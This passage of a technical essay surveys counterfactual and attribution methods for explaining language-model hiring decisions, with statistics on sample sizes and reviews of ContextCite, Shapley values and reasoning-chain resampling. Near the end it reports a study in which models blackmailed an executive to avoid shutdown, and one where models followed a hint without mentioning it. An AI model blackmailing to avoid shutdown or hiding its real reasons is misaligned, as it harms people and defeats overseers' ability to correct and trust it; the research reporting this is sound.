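Beckers objects that nothing justifies the choice of Gumbel noise. Its advocates chose it because it satisfies counterfactual stability, but many other samplers do too, and they can give different answers. In one of Beckers's examples, put in hiring terms, a file has a 30% chance of "reject", 40% of "hold" and 30% of "advance", and the model writes "hold". With a changed file, the chances would have been 40%, 0% and 60%. Counterfactual stability allows both remaining verdicts, but the Gumbel-max method gives "reject" a 35% chance and "advance" 65%, instead of 40% and 60%. Beckers sees no reason why an original output of "hold" should make "advance" more likely.

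In the Gumbel-max sampler, "hold" had the highest total, so the noise for "reject" and "advance" was probably not very large. "Reject" is the less likely of those two verdicts and depends more on large noise to win, so this counts against it. But the inference depends on how the sampler is built. A different sampler could produce the same three probabilities without supporting it.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* offers a partial defence, based on a 1927 theory of choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Suppose a program gives each option a score, adds independent noise of the same kind to every score, and picks the highest total. If there are more than two options and the results must match the softmax probabilities, the noise has to be Gumbel noise. This justifies using Gumbel noise over other kinds, but not the assumption that the program chooses by adding noise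 to scores. The paper admits that it relies mainly on precedent for that assumption.

Another objection is that stability favours the output that actually occurred, which is the wrong bias for someone trying to find out what would have made a difference. A counterfactual explanation needs a different result. Beckers gives the extreme case of a model with 1,000 equally likely outputs for one prompt and the same 1,000, still equally likely, for another. Stability implies that the second prompt would certainly have produced the same output as the first.

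The method has one advantage in the two-word case. The stable answer there is the lowest that the rejection rates allow, so a company that relies on it will not exaggerate how much a change would have helped. But the method will also tend to understate the effect of an irrelevant factor, which is a disadvantage for an applicant who suspects that one counted against her.

Beckers's remaining objection is that the answer depends on details nobody cares about. Suppose a program uses the date and time as its seed, and the model rejects the applicant on a Tuesday. It might have written something quite different about a better file that day than about the same better file on Wednesday. Keeping the day fixed is fair, since she asked about a different file and not a different day, but it ties the answer to that Tuesday. Beckers's own method, running the model afresh on the changed file, does not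 depend on the day.

### When the company has logged the draw

The objection about unmotivated noise is strongest when someone has to guess how the sampler works, but a company that runs its own model can read the sampler's code. If it has also kept everything needed to reproduce the original run, it can reuse the same random numbers to compute what the program would have written about another file. The result is a fact about the company's system. Beckers accepts that any counterfactual output has a probability of either 0 or 1 once the draw is known, but doubts that the draw can be known in practice, because a language model keeps no record of its own computation. The surrounding program can keep one, as Chatzi and colleagues showed by saving the random number generator's states.

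The same-draw reading then makes it definite what the explanation duty requires for a sampled decision, and an auditor with access to the log can check the company's answer. This refutes the claim that no such statement could be true. The company also needs to use its real sampler, because if it infers Gumbel noise from an assessment that its program produced in some other way, the result describes a program that never assessed the applicant.

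A true answer of this kind can still mislead. Suppose an applicant suspects sex discrimination, so the company changes her first name to a man's and reruns the model with the logged numbers, and the verdict changes to "advance". Her name did make the difference on that draw, but switching to another woman's name might also have changed the verdict, just as the captain got a happy ending with "Maeve". To find out whether the model treats men and women differently, the company would have to try many men's and women's names and compare how often the verdict changes.

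The sampler's design also affects the answer without affecting anyone's chances. Two employers could use the same model, one with the program that always puts "reject" first and the other with the program that puts "advance" first for a reworded file. Each could draw 0.30 for the applicant and reject her. If she had reworded her summary, the first employer would still have rejected her, because 0.30 is below 0.60, but the second would have advanced her, because 0.30 is below 0.40. Both employers can prove their explanations from their logs. The model gave her the same probabilities at both companies, so the explanations differ only because the programs list the two outcomes in different orders.

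## Comparing probabilities instead of single outputs

If the two employers compared probabilities instead of single outputs, they would agree that rewording the summary lowers the applicant's chance of rejection from 70% to 60%. This comparison needs no record of the random draw, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

### Running the model on the changed file

Pearl's method moves all the chance in a system into background variables. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) introduces models in which each variable instead has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. If all of a variable's direct causes would have had the same values as in the actual run, the variable would have had the same value too. If any of them would have been different, the variable follows its ordinary distribution given the new values, regardless of its value in the actual run.

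From this, Beckers derives a simple result for language models. Every token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. If the prompt had been different, no token would have had the same causes as before, so every token would follow its ordinary distribution. In symbols, let x be the actual prompt, y the actual output, x′ the changed prompt and z some other output. Then

P*(z | x′; x, y) = P(z | x′)

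The left side is the probability that the model would have written z if the prompt had been x′, given that it actually received x and wrote y. The right side is the ordinary probability that the model writes z when it receives x′. So the company runs the model many times on the file with two more years of experience added (change A) and finds that the applicant would have had an 80% chance of getting through.

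The same result follows if the model's outcomes for the two files are statistically independent. If p is the rejection rate for the original file and q is the rate for the changed one, both files are rejected in a share pq of the four kinds of draw described earlier. The probability that the rejected applicant would have got through with the change is then (p − pq)/p = 1 − q. This is 80% for change A and 40% for the reworded summary (change B). Both figures lie within the limits that hold for every sampler, which were 71% to 100% for A and 14% to 57% for B.

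Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, defends independence by arguing that a causal model should contain only variables that correspond to something real. If the model already contains every real cause, nothing else could link the two outcomes. But Beckers also accepts Pearl's method when the background variables are real, and a random number in the company's log is as real as the file. Beckers replies that computer scientists usually describe a probabilistic program by its probabilities and ignore how a particular machine generates random numbers. That is a good reason to prefer the simpler description for most purposes, but it doesn't make the same-draw answer false.

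The result also depends on how the company has built its system, because Beckers notes that the result fails for processes in which each step depends only on the step before. Suppose one model summarises the file, and a second model sees only the summary and gives the verdict. With the reworded file, the first model writes the same summary as before half the time. The second model rejects the applicant 80% of the time after that summary and 40% of the time after any other. On a new run, the chance of rejection is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%. But Beckers's rule implies that if the summary had been the same, the applicant would still have been rejected, so the counterfactual chance of rejection is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. A company that estimated this chance by rerunning the system would exaggerate how much the rewording would have helped.

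*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) objects that counterfactuals that keep actual outcomes fixed in this way are useless for prediction. It argues that a policymaker who relied on them could conclude that tossing a coin is a good way to settle diplomatic relations. The applicant would make the same mistake if she took a counterfactual that keeps her rejection fixed to mean that the model will reject the same file next time.

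### Which changes count as explanations

Many changes to a file might have led to a different result, and most of them explain nothing. Beckers proposes a rule for selecting the outputs that are worth mentioning. An alternative output z qualifies if

d(z, y) / d(x′, x) ≥ ε  and  P(z | x′) ≥ P(y | x)

Here d measures distance and ε is a threshold greater than 1. The new output must differ a lot from the actual one, relative to the change in the prompt, and it must be at least as likely with the changed prompt as the actual output was with the actual prompt. Any complete assessment has a tiny probability, so in hiring it makes sense to apply the rule only to the verdict. If both changes to the file are small enough to meet the distance condition, change A qualifies because "advance" would have had a probability of 80%, which is higher than the 70% that "reject" actually had. Change B fails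 because "advance" would have had a probability of only 40%.

Those are sensible results, but the rule goes wrong when the actual output was unlikely. Suppose the model rejects someone whose file had only a 10% chance of rejection. A change that lowered the chance of "advance" from 90% to 40% would qualify, because 40% is more than 10%, even though it would raise the chance of rejection from 10% to 60%. The rule also needs to require that the change make the actual result less likely. Beckers has not yet tested the rule on a real model.

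### Searching a prompt for explanations

Goethals and colleagues have built and tested a method that searches for explanations. They describe four obstacles to using the standard methods on generated text. Those methods are designed for outputs that are numbers or categories, but a language model returns a whole document. The methods also treat the input as an unordered set of features, although word order matters in a prompt. It is unclear what should replace a deleted passage. And running the same prompt again may change the result.

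Their solution to the varying documents is a second program, a classifier, which judges one characteristic of each output, such as whether it is toxic. The user decides whether to test words, sentences or larger units. The search replaces each unit with underscores, which leaves the rest of the text in order and signals to the model that something is missing. To deal with chance, it runs every prompt several times and combines the classifier's judgements into one score. The steps are:

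1. Run the original prompt and compute its score. If the score does not exceed the threshold, stop.
2. Mask each unit in turn, run the new prompt the same number of times, and compute its score.
3. Report every unit whose masking brings the score below the threshold.
4. Combine the remaining units into sets and test the smallest sets first. When a set succeeds, report it and skip all larger sets that contain it.
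5. Stop after a fixed number of explanations or a fixed time, which in the experiments were five explanations and 60 seconds.

The choice of score affects which explanation the search returns. For the story about a dog, "horrible" counted as an explanation because the average score had to be positive. If very negative stories had been required to become very rare instead, the search would have returned a different explanation or none.

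The three larger tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In one test, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story as left, centre or right. Goethals and colleagues selected headlines that mostly led to right-leaning stories, ran each version of a headline 10 times, and set a threshold of five right-leaning stories. A headline reporting that the politician RFK Jr. had challenged Trump to a debate led to eight right-leaning stories with each model. Masking "RFK" reduced Llama's count to three, and masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's to zero.

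They then collected the 20 words that most often explained right-leaning stories and looked for them in headlines they had not yet used. The 100 headlines with the most of these words led OLMo to write right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%. Both differences were statistically significant, so the words affect the stories' leaning in general, but this doesn't confirm the explanation of any single story.

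The evidence from the other two tests is weaker. For toxicity, Goethals and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each and looked for changes that reduced toxic outputs to fewer than five in 100. OLMo wrote toxic text 3.0% of the time when given new prompts built from five words in the explanations, and 2.3% of the time when the five words were chosen at random from the same toxic prompts. The paper reports no significance test for this small difference. In the last test, they masked whole sentences in long story prompts and measured negative sentiment over 10 runs. Paraphrasing the sentences the search had identified reduced the average from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences also reduced it, to 0.31.

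In hiring, the last word of the assessment can replace the classifier, and the score is the share of runs that end in "reject". The method would take a lot of computation, since testing every word of a 300-word file 10 times takes 3,000 runs before the search tries any pairs of words. Goethals and colleagues also point out that it cannot explain a model's default behaviour. If a model rejects almost everyone, no change to one file will bring the score below the threshold, and the search will return nothing, which would at least suggest that the cause lies in the system rather than the file.

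Another drawback of masking for job applicants is that it can only remove information. It can show that a gap in the applicant's employment counted against her, but not that two more years of experience would have helped, because those years are not in the file. The general method allows other replacements, so the company could add experience instead, but someone would first have to decide which additions to test.

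### How many runs a comparison needs

Ten runs are too few for many of these comparisons. If a change leaves the true chance of rejection at 60%, about 17% of 10-run tests will show fewer than five rejections, and the search will wrongly report the change as an explanation. Goethals and colleagues also list words with a score of exactly five. If a change with five rejections counts as an explanation, the error rate rises to 37%.

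The applicant's own file causes a similar problem at the start of the search. The file has a 70% chance of rejection, but in 15% of tests the model rejects it five times or fewer. In those tests, the search stops at step 1 because it finds nothing to explain, although the model did reject her.

A standard formula gives the number of runs that each file needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

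As before, p and q are the true rejection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, meaning that a change with no effect will appear to have an effect in 5% of tests. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning that the test will detect the difference between p and q 80% of the time.

| Comparison | Rejection rates | Runs per file |
|---|---|---|
| Actual file and change A | 70% and 20% | about 12 |
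| Actual file and change B | 70% and 60% | about 350 |

The formula is an approximation, and a stricter test of change A would need nearly 20 runs per file. Change B needs about 25 times as many runs as change A because the difference is five times smaller. That is still affordable, since 700 runs would cost about 60 cents with GPT-6 Luna and $7 with GPT-6.1 Sol at the prices mentioned earlier for screening real CVs.

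Researchers often use far fewer runs. *The Invisible Lottery* (2026), which tests how small cues in a prompt affect the code that models write, used 35 to 40 per condition. It reports that this gave only a 25% to 28% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point shift from a starting rate of 50%. Its main effects were much larger (40 to 90 points), so they are not in doubt. But a company that tested change B with 40 runs and found no significant difference would have learned very little about whether the change had a 15-point effect.

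A company may also want to know whether a change affects the whole assessment and not just the verdict. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test for this:

1. Collect the same number of outputs from the original prompt and the changed one.
2. Measure how similar the original prompt's outputs are to one another, and how similar they are to the changed prompt's outputs. A separate program, an embedding model, does this by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
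3. Calculate the gap between these two sets of similarities.
4. Mix all the outputs together, split them at random into two groups and calculate the gap again. Repeat this many times.

If the original gap is larger than almost all the gaps from the random splits, chance is an unlikely explanation. If c of the B random splits give a gap at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B).

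In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models a medical question and told them to play a role. Telling GPT-4 to act as a doctor, a nurse or another medical professional made no significant difference, while telling it to act as a comedian did. The smaller models showed no such pattern. The results also depended on the embedding model. With three others, all eight roles, including the medical ones, made a significant difference. In prompts of 800 tokens or more, no role had a detectable effect. A job description and a CV together can be that long, so a test of this kind could miss a real effect on an applicant's assessment. Counting verdicts avoids the embedding problem, because a verdict such as "reject" can be read directly from the assessment.

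### Testing many changes

False findings become more likely as the company tests more changes. Suppose it masks 20 phrases, one at a time, and none of them affects the outcome, so the chance of rejection stays at 70%. With 10 runs per masked file, each file has a 4.7% chance of receiving fewer than five rejections. There is a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 files does so, in which case the company would tell the applicant that an irrelevant phrase explained her rejection.

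Significance tests have the same problem. With 20 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 changes, the level becomes 0.25%, and the number of runs needed roughly doubles, from 12 to 22 for change A and from about 350 to about 670 for change B.

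Reporting the smallest change that succeeds is particularly unreliable. Suppose the company tests four amounts of extra experience, starting with the smallest. It runs each file 10 times and reports the first amount that gets fewer than five rejections.

| Extra experience | True chance of rejection | Chance of fewer than five rejections | Chance that the company reports this amount |
|---|---|---|---|
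| 6 months | 60% | 17% | 17% |
| 12 months | 50% | 38% | 31% |
| 18 months | 35% | 75% | 39% |
| 24 months | 20% | 97% | 12% |

The correct answer is 18 months, the smallest amount that brings the true chance of rejection below 50%. The company reports it only 39% of the time, and nearly half the time it reports too few months. If it ran each file 100 times, it would still be right only 53% of the time, because the true chance of rejection with 12 extra months is exactly 50%, and no reasonable number of runs will reliably show that it isn't below 50%.

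The company can reduce these errors by using one set of runs to find a candidate change and a fresh set to test it. The score from the search is biased because the company selected the change for its low score. Fresh runs remove that bias, but the change identified as smallest can still vary when several candidates are close to the threshold. It would be safer to report the estimated chance of rejection for each amount of experience, so the applicant can see how it falls.

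### When any rewording has an effect

More runs create a different problem because almost any edit then shows some effect. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. Adding full stops to his initials raised the share of "Yes" answers from 87.0% to 94.8% over 168,700 runs of each version. The effect is real, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the answer.

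Their remedy is to compare the changed prompt with a family of rewordings that the user considers equivalent. The difference counts only if the changed prompt's rate is far enough from the nearest rate in that family. Suppose 10 harmless rewordings of the applicant's file have rejection rates between 62% and 76%. The 20% for change A is 42 points away from the nearest rate, but the 60% for change B is only two points away. Even if many runs confirm that the new summary makes a difference, that difference is about as large as one would expect from any rewording.

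Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much this comparison can matter in *Compared to What?*. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, and when they only paraphrased a sentence, it did so 14.1% of the time. Without the second figure, the first would look like evidence of bias.

They also reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice, which had concluded that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Of 24 combinations of an edit, a question and a model, 14 showed effects larger than the variation between repeated runs. Twelve of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase that changed about as many words. A company that accounts for variation between runs but not for the effect of rewording could therefore report many factors that matter no more than a paraphrase.

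The same problem probably affects the explanations that Goethals and colleagues found. For the headline about RFK Jr. and Trump, masking the word "to" reduced OLMo's right-leaning stories from eight in 10 to one in 10. That difference is too large to be chance, but "to" is unlikely to have made the stories right-leaning. More likely, the row of underscores disrupted the model. One could test this by comparing the effect of masking each word with the effect of masking other words of similar length.

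A comparison with paraphrases can also hide real effects. Some paraphrases change the meaning slightly, which makes the standard too strict, and Yang and colleagues' reanalysis covered only 100 cases. Their method did detect bias in another test, where they changed the gender in biographies of professors and nurses. The model Qwen3-32B was less likely to label someone a professor if the biography described a woman. The shift was consistent but rarely large enough to change the answer, so a company that counted only changed verdicts could easily miss it. A shift of that size might still decide the result for a borderline applicant.

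### A tendency and a single decision

All these methods describe how the model tends to decide, while the applicant asked about one decision. Suppose another person submits an identical file and advances. The company could tell both applicants that they had a 70% chance of rejection, which would have been 20% with more experience. Those figures cannot explain why the model rejected one and advanced the other.

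A defender can reply that the applicant's file determines only how likely each output is and has no influence on the random draw. If she wants to know what in her file led to the rejection, the answer therefore has to be about those probabilities.

The reply is slightly overstated, because the file and the sampler together also determine what would happen on each possible draw. But the applicant would learn nothing from the sampler's details about how the model assessed her experience or summary, so the probabilities still cover everything in the file that a reasonable applicant would want to know about.

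Beckers would treat the 80% as the probability that this applicant would have got through on this occasion, not merely as a statement about other runs. On Beckers's theory, the ordinary and counterfactual distributions have different meanings but the same numbers, so we can learn the counterfactual probability from other runs. This depends on treating the draw as genuine chance and not as a number in the company's log.

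Even a correct counterfactual probability may not show what caused the rejection. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives a separate definition of when one thing actually caused another, which would be unnecessary if comparing probabilities were enough.

The objection matters less when the change would very probably have reversed the decision. Two more years of experience would almost certainly have done so under the 11-run vote, so few applicants would feel that the company had avoided their question by describing a tendency. The tendency leaves more of the decision unexplained when the company uses a single run.

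The objection is strongest when the result was unlikely. Suppose the model rejected a file that it had only a 10% chance of rejecting. No change to the file could have lowered that chance by more than ten percentage points, and a search with a threshold of 50% would almost always stop at step 1. The comparison would correctly show that nothing in the file made rejection likely. The applicant would still want to know why she was turned down, and the true answer is that the company ran the model once and she was unlucky.

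## Attributing a given text to parts of the prompt

A rejection rate covers every assessment the model might have written, but the applicant received only one. An attribution method keeps that assessment fixed, removes parts of the prompt, and computes how probable the same text would then have been. Parts whose removal makes the text much less probable get high scores.

Computing the probability of an existing assessment requires no new random draws. The program gives the network the prompt and the assessment, reads off the probability of each token in the assessment, and multiplies these probabilities. The result is the same every time, apart from rounding differences.

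### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply this idea to the sentences of a document that a model has used to write a response. Their method has four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each sentence and delete the sentences that come up tails.
2. Compute the probability p of the original response given the sentences that are left, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Repeat this with new coin tosses, 32 times in the basic version.
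4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the converted probability from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its attribution score.

For most responses p is so small that the converted value is practically the log-probability. Let yᵢ be this value in trial i, and let vᵢⱼ be 1 if trial i kept sentence j and 0 if it did not. The fit chooses the weights wⱼ and a constant b that minimise

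Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The λ term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits the data, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, and it greatly reduces the number of trials needed. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough to pick out the two sentences that mattered most in a document of 98. An ordinary regression would have needed at least 99 trials.

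To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the top-ranked sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing other sentences at random. They used two small open models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat several alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time.

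One of ContextCite's apparent failures is good evidence that it works. The researchers had planted a string of characters in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make a model refuse to summarise the article. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the planted string.

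ContextCite's scores measure which parts of the prompt caused a text, whether or not those parts support it. If the screening model mistakes a year of part-time study in the applicant's file for a year of unemployment, nothing in the file supports the resulting assessment. ContextCite can still identify the misread line, which the applicant would need to contest the decision.

The method has weaknesses that matter for a job application. Each trial deletes about half the sentences, and the model's response to half a CV may be a poor guide to how it would respond to small changes in a complete one. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next. In an example from the paper, Charlie lives in New York and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, but if the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John.

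### Shapley values and cheaper methods

Repeated information causes another problem. Suppose the summary and the employment history in the applicant's file both mention that her last job lasted only four months. The model rejects her 70% of the time if at least one mention is present, and 40% of the time if neither is. Removing either mention alone has no effect, so a method that removes one part at a time gives both a score of zero.

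The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a part's contribution over all combinations of the other parts. If there are n parts and v(S) is the result when only the parts in S are present, the score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of  [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

A mention of the four-month job adds nothing to the rejection rate when the other mention is present and 30 percentage points when the other is absent. Each mention therefore scores the average, 15 points, and the two scores add up to the full effect of 30. A linear fit to the same rates would also give each mention 15 points, but it would predict a rejection rate of 62.5% with one mention left, when the true rate is 70%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to be least reliable in cases like this.

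Shapley values take a lot of computation because a file of just 30 sentences has more than a billion combinations. Kernel SHAP, a standard approximation, tests only a sample of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite identified more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few trials.

Shapley values also assume that v(S) has one value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that if a program reruns the model every time it needs v(S), the scores may no longer add up to the full effect. The formula uses most combinations more than once, with opposite signs, and these terms cancel out in the total when v(S) is the same each time. If the company records one verdict per run, two runs on a file with one mention of the four-month job give different verdicts 42% of the time, and the terms then don't cancel.

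Storing and reusing the first result for each combination makes the scores add up again, but Naudot and colleagues warn that users may then think the model is less random than it is. Neither problem arises if the company instead measures the probability of a fixed text, because that probability does not vary between calls.

*MaxShapley* (2025), a method for search engines that write answers from web pages, also keeps the answer fixed. A language model judges how well each page supports each point in the displayed answer. *MaxShapley* reports that this gives more stable scores than regenerating and grading a whole answer for every combination of pages. But these scores measure support, and a page can support an answer without having caused it.

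*AttriBoT* (2024) aims to reduce the computation needed by approximating the effect of removing one part of the prompt at a time, for example by using a smaller model as a stand-in. It finds that smaller stand-ins give less faithful scores. A company that rents its screening model and analyses a small open one instead may therefore produce explanations that don't hold for the model it rents.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found a simple average of these weights unreliable, since it nearly matched ContextCite with one model but did badly with the other. The newer method learns how to combine the weights into scores. When the researchers used these scores to cut irrelevant passages from a prompt, the model's answers improved more than when they used a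 linear fit with 32 trials, and the method took less computation than running the model once.

### When the wording changes but the decision does not

All these savings depend on scoring one exact text, but the applicant cares about the decision, and a part of the prompt can affect the two differently. Suppose, for example, that the model can write only three assessments of her file, and that she received the one about the gap in her employment.

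| Assessment | Actual file | Without the employment gap | Without the four-month job |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gap in employment. Reject." | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| "Changes jobs too often. Reject." | 40% | 69% | 10% |
| "Relevant skills. Advance." | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| **Total probability of rejection** | **70%** | **70%** | **40%** |

Removing the gap makes the text of her assessment 30 times less probable, so the gap gets a high score. Removing both mentions of the four-month job leaves the probability of that text at 30%, so the job gets a score of zero. But removing the gap would not have changed her chance of rejection, while removing the job would have lowered it to 40%. The scores correctly measure how much each detail affected the probability of this wording, but they are wrong as a measure of its effect on the decision.

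Citing the gap is no use as a counterfactual explanation, because she would have received the same verdict without it. A defender of the scores could still say that the gap caused the verdict on this run, and that her job changes were only a backup that would have produced the same verdict if the gap had not. That may be a fair answer to why the model wrote what it did.

Longer texts make the problem worse because small effects multiply. If an edit to the file makes each token of a 200-token assessment 5% less probable, the whole text becomes about 28,000 times less probable (1/0.95²⁰⁰), even if the model would have expressed the same judgement in slightly different words.

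The company can fix this by adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express the same decision, which gives the rejection rate, R(x), again. Nobody can list every possible assessment, so the company has to estimate the sum by sampling, which means it needs new runs after all. Using 32 random removals with 100 runs each would take 3,200 runs. At the prices mentioned earlier, these would cost about $3 per applicant with GPT-6 Luna or $31 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Each estimated rate would still have a standard error of up to five percentage points.

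The company could try to save money by reusing one batch of assessments. It would sample m assessments y₁, …, yₘ from the actual file x, and estimate the rejection rate for a changed file x′ as

(1/m) · Σ over the rejections of P(yᵢ | x′) / P(yᵢ | x)

Statisticians call this importance sampling. It works in the small example. If 100 runs produce the three assessments in the expected proportions, the estimate without the gap is (30 × 1/30 + 40 × 69/40)/100, or 70%. With real assessments, however, the ratios can differ by factors of thousands, and a few texts then dominate the estimate. The method also fails if the changed file leads to assessments that the actual file almost never produces, which might happen if the change adds two years of experience.

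Another shortcut is to compare texts by meaning. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does this with MExGen, an attribution method developed largely at IBM. MExGen changes only a few parts of the prompt at a time, so the changed prompts stay closer to the original than those produced by ContextCite's random deletions. It can score either the log-probability of the original text or the similarity between that text and a new output. The similarity scores also work with commercial services that return no probabilities, but they require a new output for each changed prompt, so random variation between outputs affects the scores again.

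Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that log-probability ranked the parts of a prompt noticeably differently from the similarity scores. In their tests on news summaries, log-probability did well whichever score they used to evaluate it. But when they showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought a similarity score better explained how the model had produced its summary. This survey measured how convincing people found the explanations, not how accurate they were, so a company that chose its explanations by how well applicants received them could end up with the less accurate kind.

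ContextCite can score any part of a response, given the text before it. If it scored only the word "reject" in the example, every part of the file would get a score of zero, because once the model has written "Gap in employment.", it always writes "Reject.", whatever the company removes from the file. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same failure with the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the sentence before it, so the method may not trace it back to the document. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a newer method called FlashTrace deals with this by following influence back through the generated words for a limited number of steps.

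### Models that reason before they answer

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the model itself generates most of the text that leads directly to the verdict. An early sampled word can determine the result. In the earlier example, the assessment began with "Strong", "Limited" or "Some", and the applicant could succeed only if it began with "Strong".

Suppose her assessment began with "Limited", which made her rejection certain. Using the probabilities given earlier, if the program had drawn one of the other two words, her chance of rejection would have been (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.25)/0.65, or 54%. The file made "Limited" one of three likely openings, and the random draw selected it.

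Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure this kind of influence for whole sentences. They restart the model 100 times just before a sentence and 100 times just after it. From the runs that start before it, they keep those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. The importance of sentence S is then

D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

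where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

They applied this to 20 chains of reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than those in which it calculated.

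One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its 13th sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Another method, which needs less computation, interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It did not detect the 13th sentence's importance because the useful calculations came later.

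In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling on a task much closer to the running example. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, and changed only the candidate's name and email address to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They ran every prompt in an existing collection 100 times and selected eight whose answers varied. On average, 46% of the answers to these eight favoured an interview. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains of reasoning and restarted the model once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview.

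Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified made rejection much more likely. Mentioning something unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual in English and Spanish, often raised the chance of rejection too. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because earlier sentences had already determined the answer. An explanation based on which sentences usually accompany a rejection would have ranked that sentence first.

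The names affected the reasoning but were not given as reasons in it. Sentences that appeared more often for the Black woman than for the white man tended to raise the chance of an interview, although the correlation was weak (0.25). A separate regression suggested that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés. The study deliberately used borderline cases, so it does not show how large the effect is for most candidates.

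This is a serious problem for any method that keeps the reasoning fixed. If the company removes the applicant's name but leaves in place the sentences that the name made more likely, most of the name's effect stays in the text. Macar and colleagues showed this more directly in another experiment. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor thought the answer was B, and chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt that had no hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The effect usually built up gradually rather than coming from a single sentence.

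Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to identify the sentences that most affected its output. In a test in which four models blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down, sentences about self-preservation seemed to give the motive. Macar and colleagues removed each sentence repeatedly until its content stopped coming back, and found that sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed the executive, while sentences that planned the blackmail had more. This is also a reason to be cautious about a model's own account of its reasons.

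How one changes the reasoning also matters. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on how often the model blackmailed, while sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects. If the company tests an assessment by writing the replacement sentences itself, it may wrongly conclude that the originals did not matter.

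Resampling a chain of 144 sentences with 100 restarts per sentence takes 14,400 partial runs, and the company must be able to restart the model in the middle of its reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that needs less computation. It keeps the chain fixed and estimates how much each step raises the log-probability of later ones. The number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of steps. On five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's scores predicted the effects of changes better than the alternatives' scores did.

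But AttriCoT examines a single chain, and Macar and colleagues argue that one chain is not enough to understand why a model reached its answer. AttriCoT's scores also concern the probability of particular words, and explaining the wording is still not the same as explaining the decision.

Scores for individual tokens can be even harder to turn into an explanation. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studied how a suggestion in the prompt influenced models' reasoning, and found that the highest scores fell mostly on spaces, punctuation and words from the question. The influence may pass through those tokens, since other studies have found that models can use filler tokens in their reasoning. But an applicant would learn nothing from being told that a line break contributed to her rejection.

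### From a ranking to a change

An attribution score ranks the parts of the prompt by influence but does not name a change that would have altered the result, so even a perfect score is not a counterfactual explanation. If the four-month job ranked highest, the applicant would still not know whether a job of eight months would have been long enough. Like masking, a score covers only what is already in the file.

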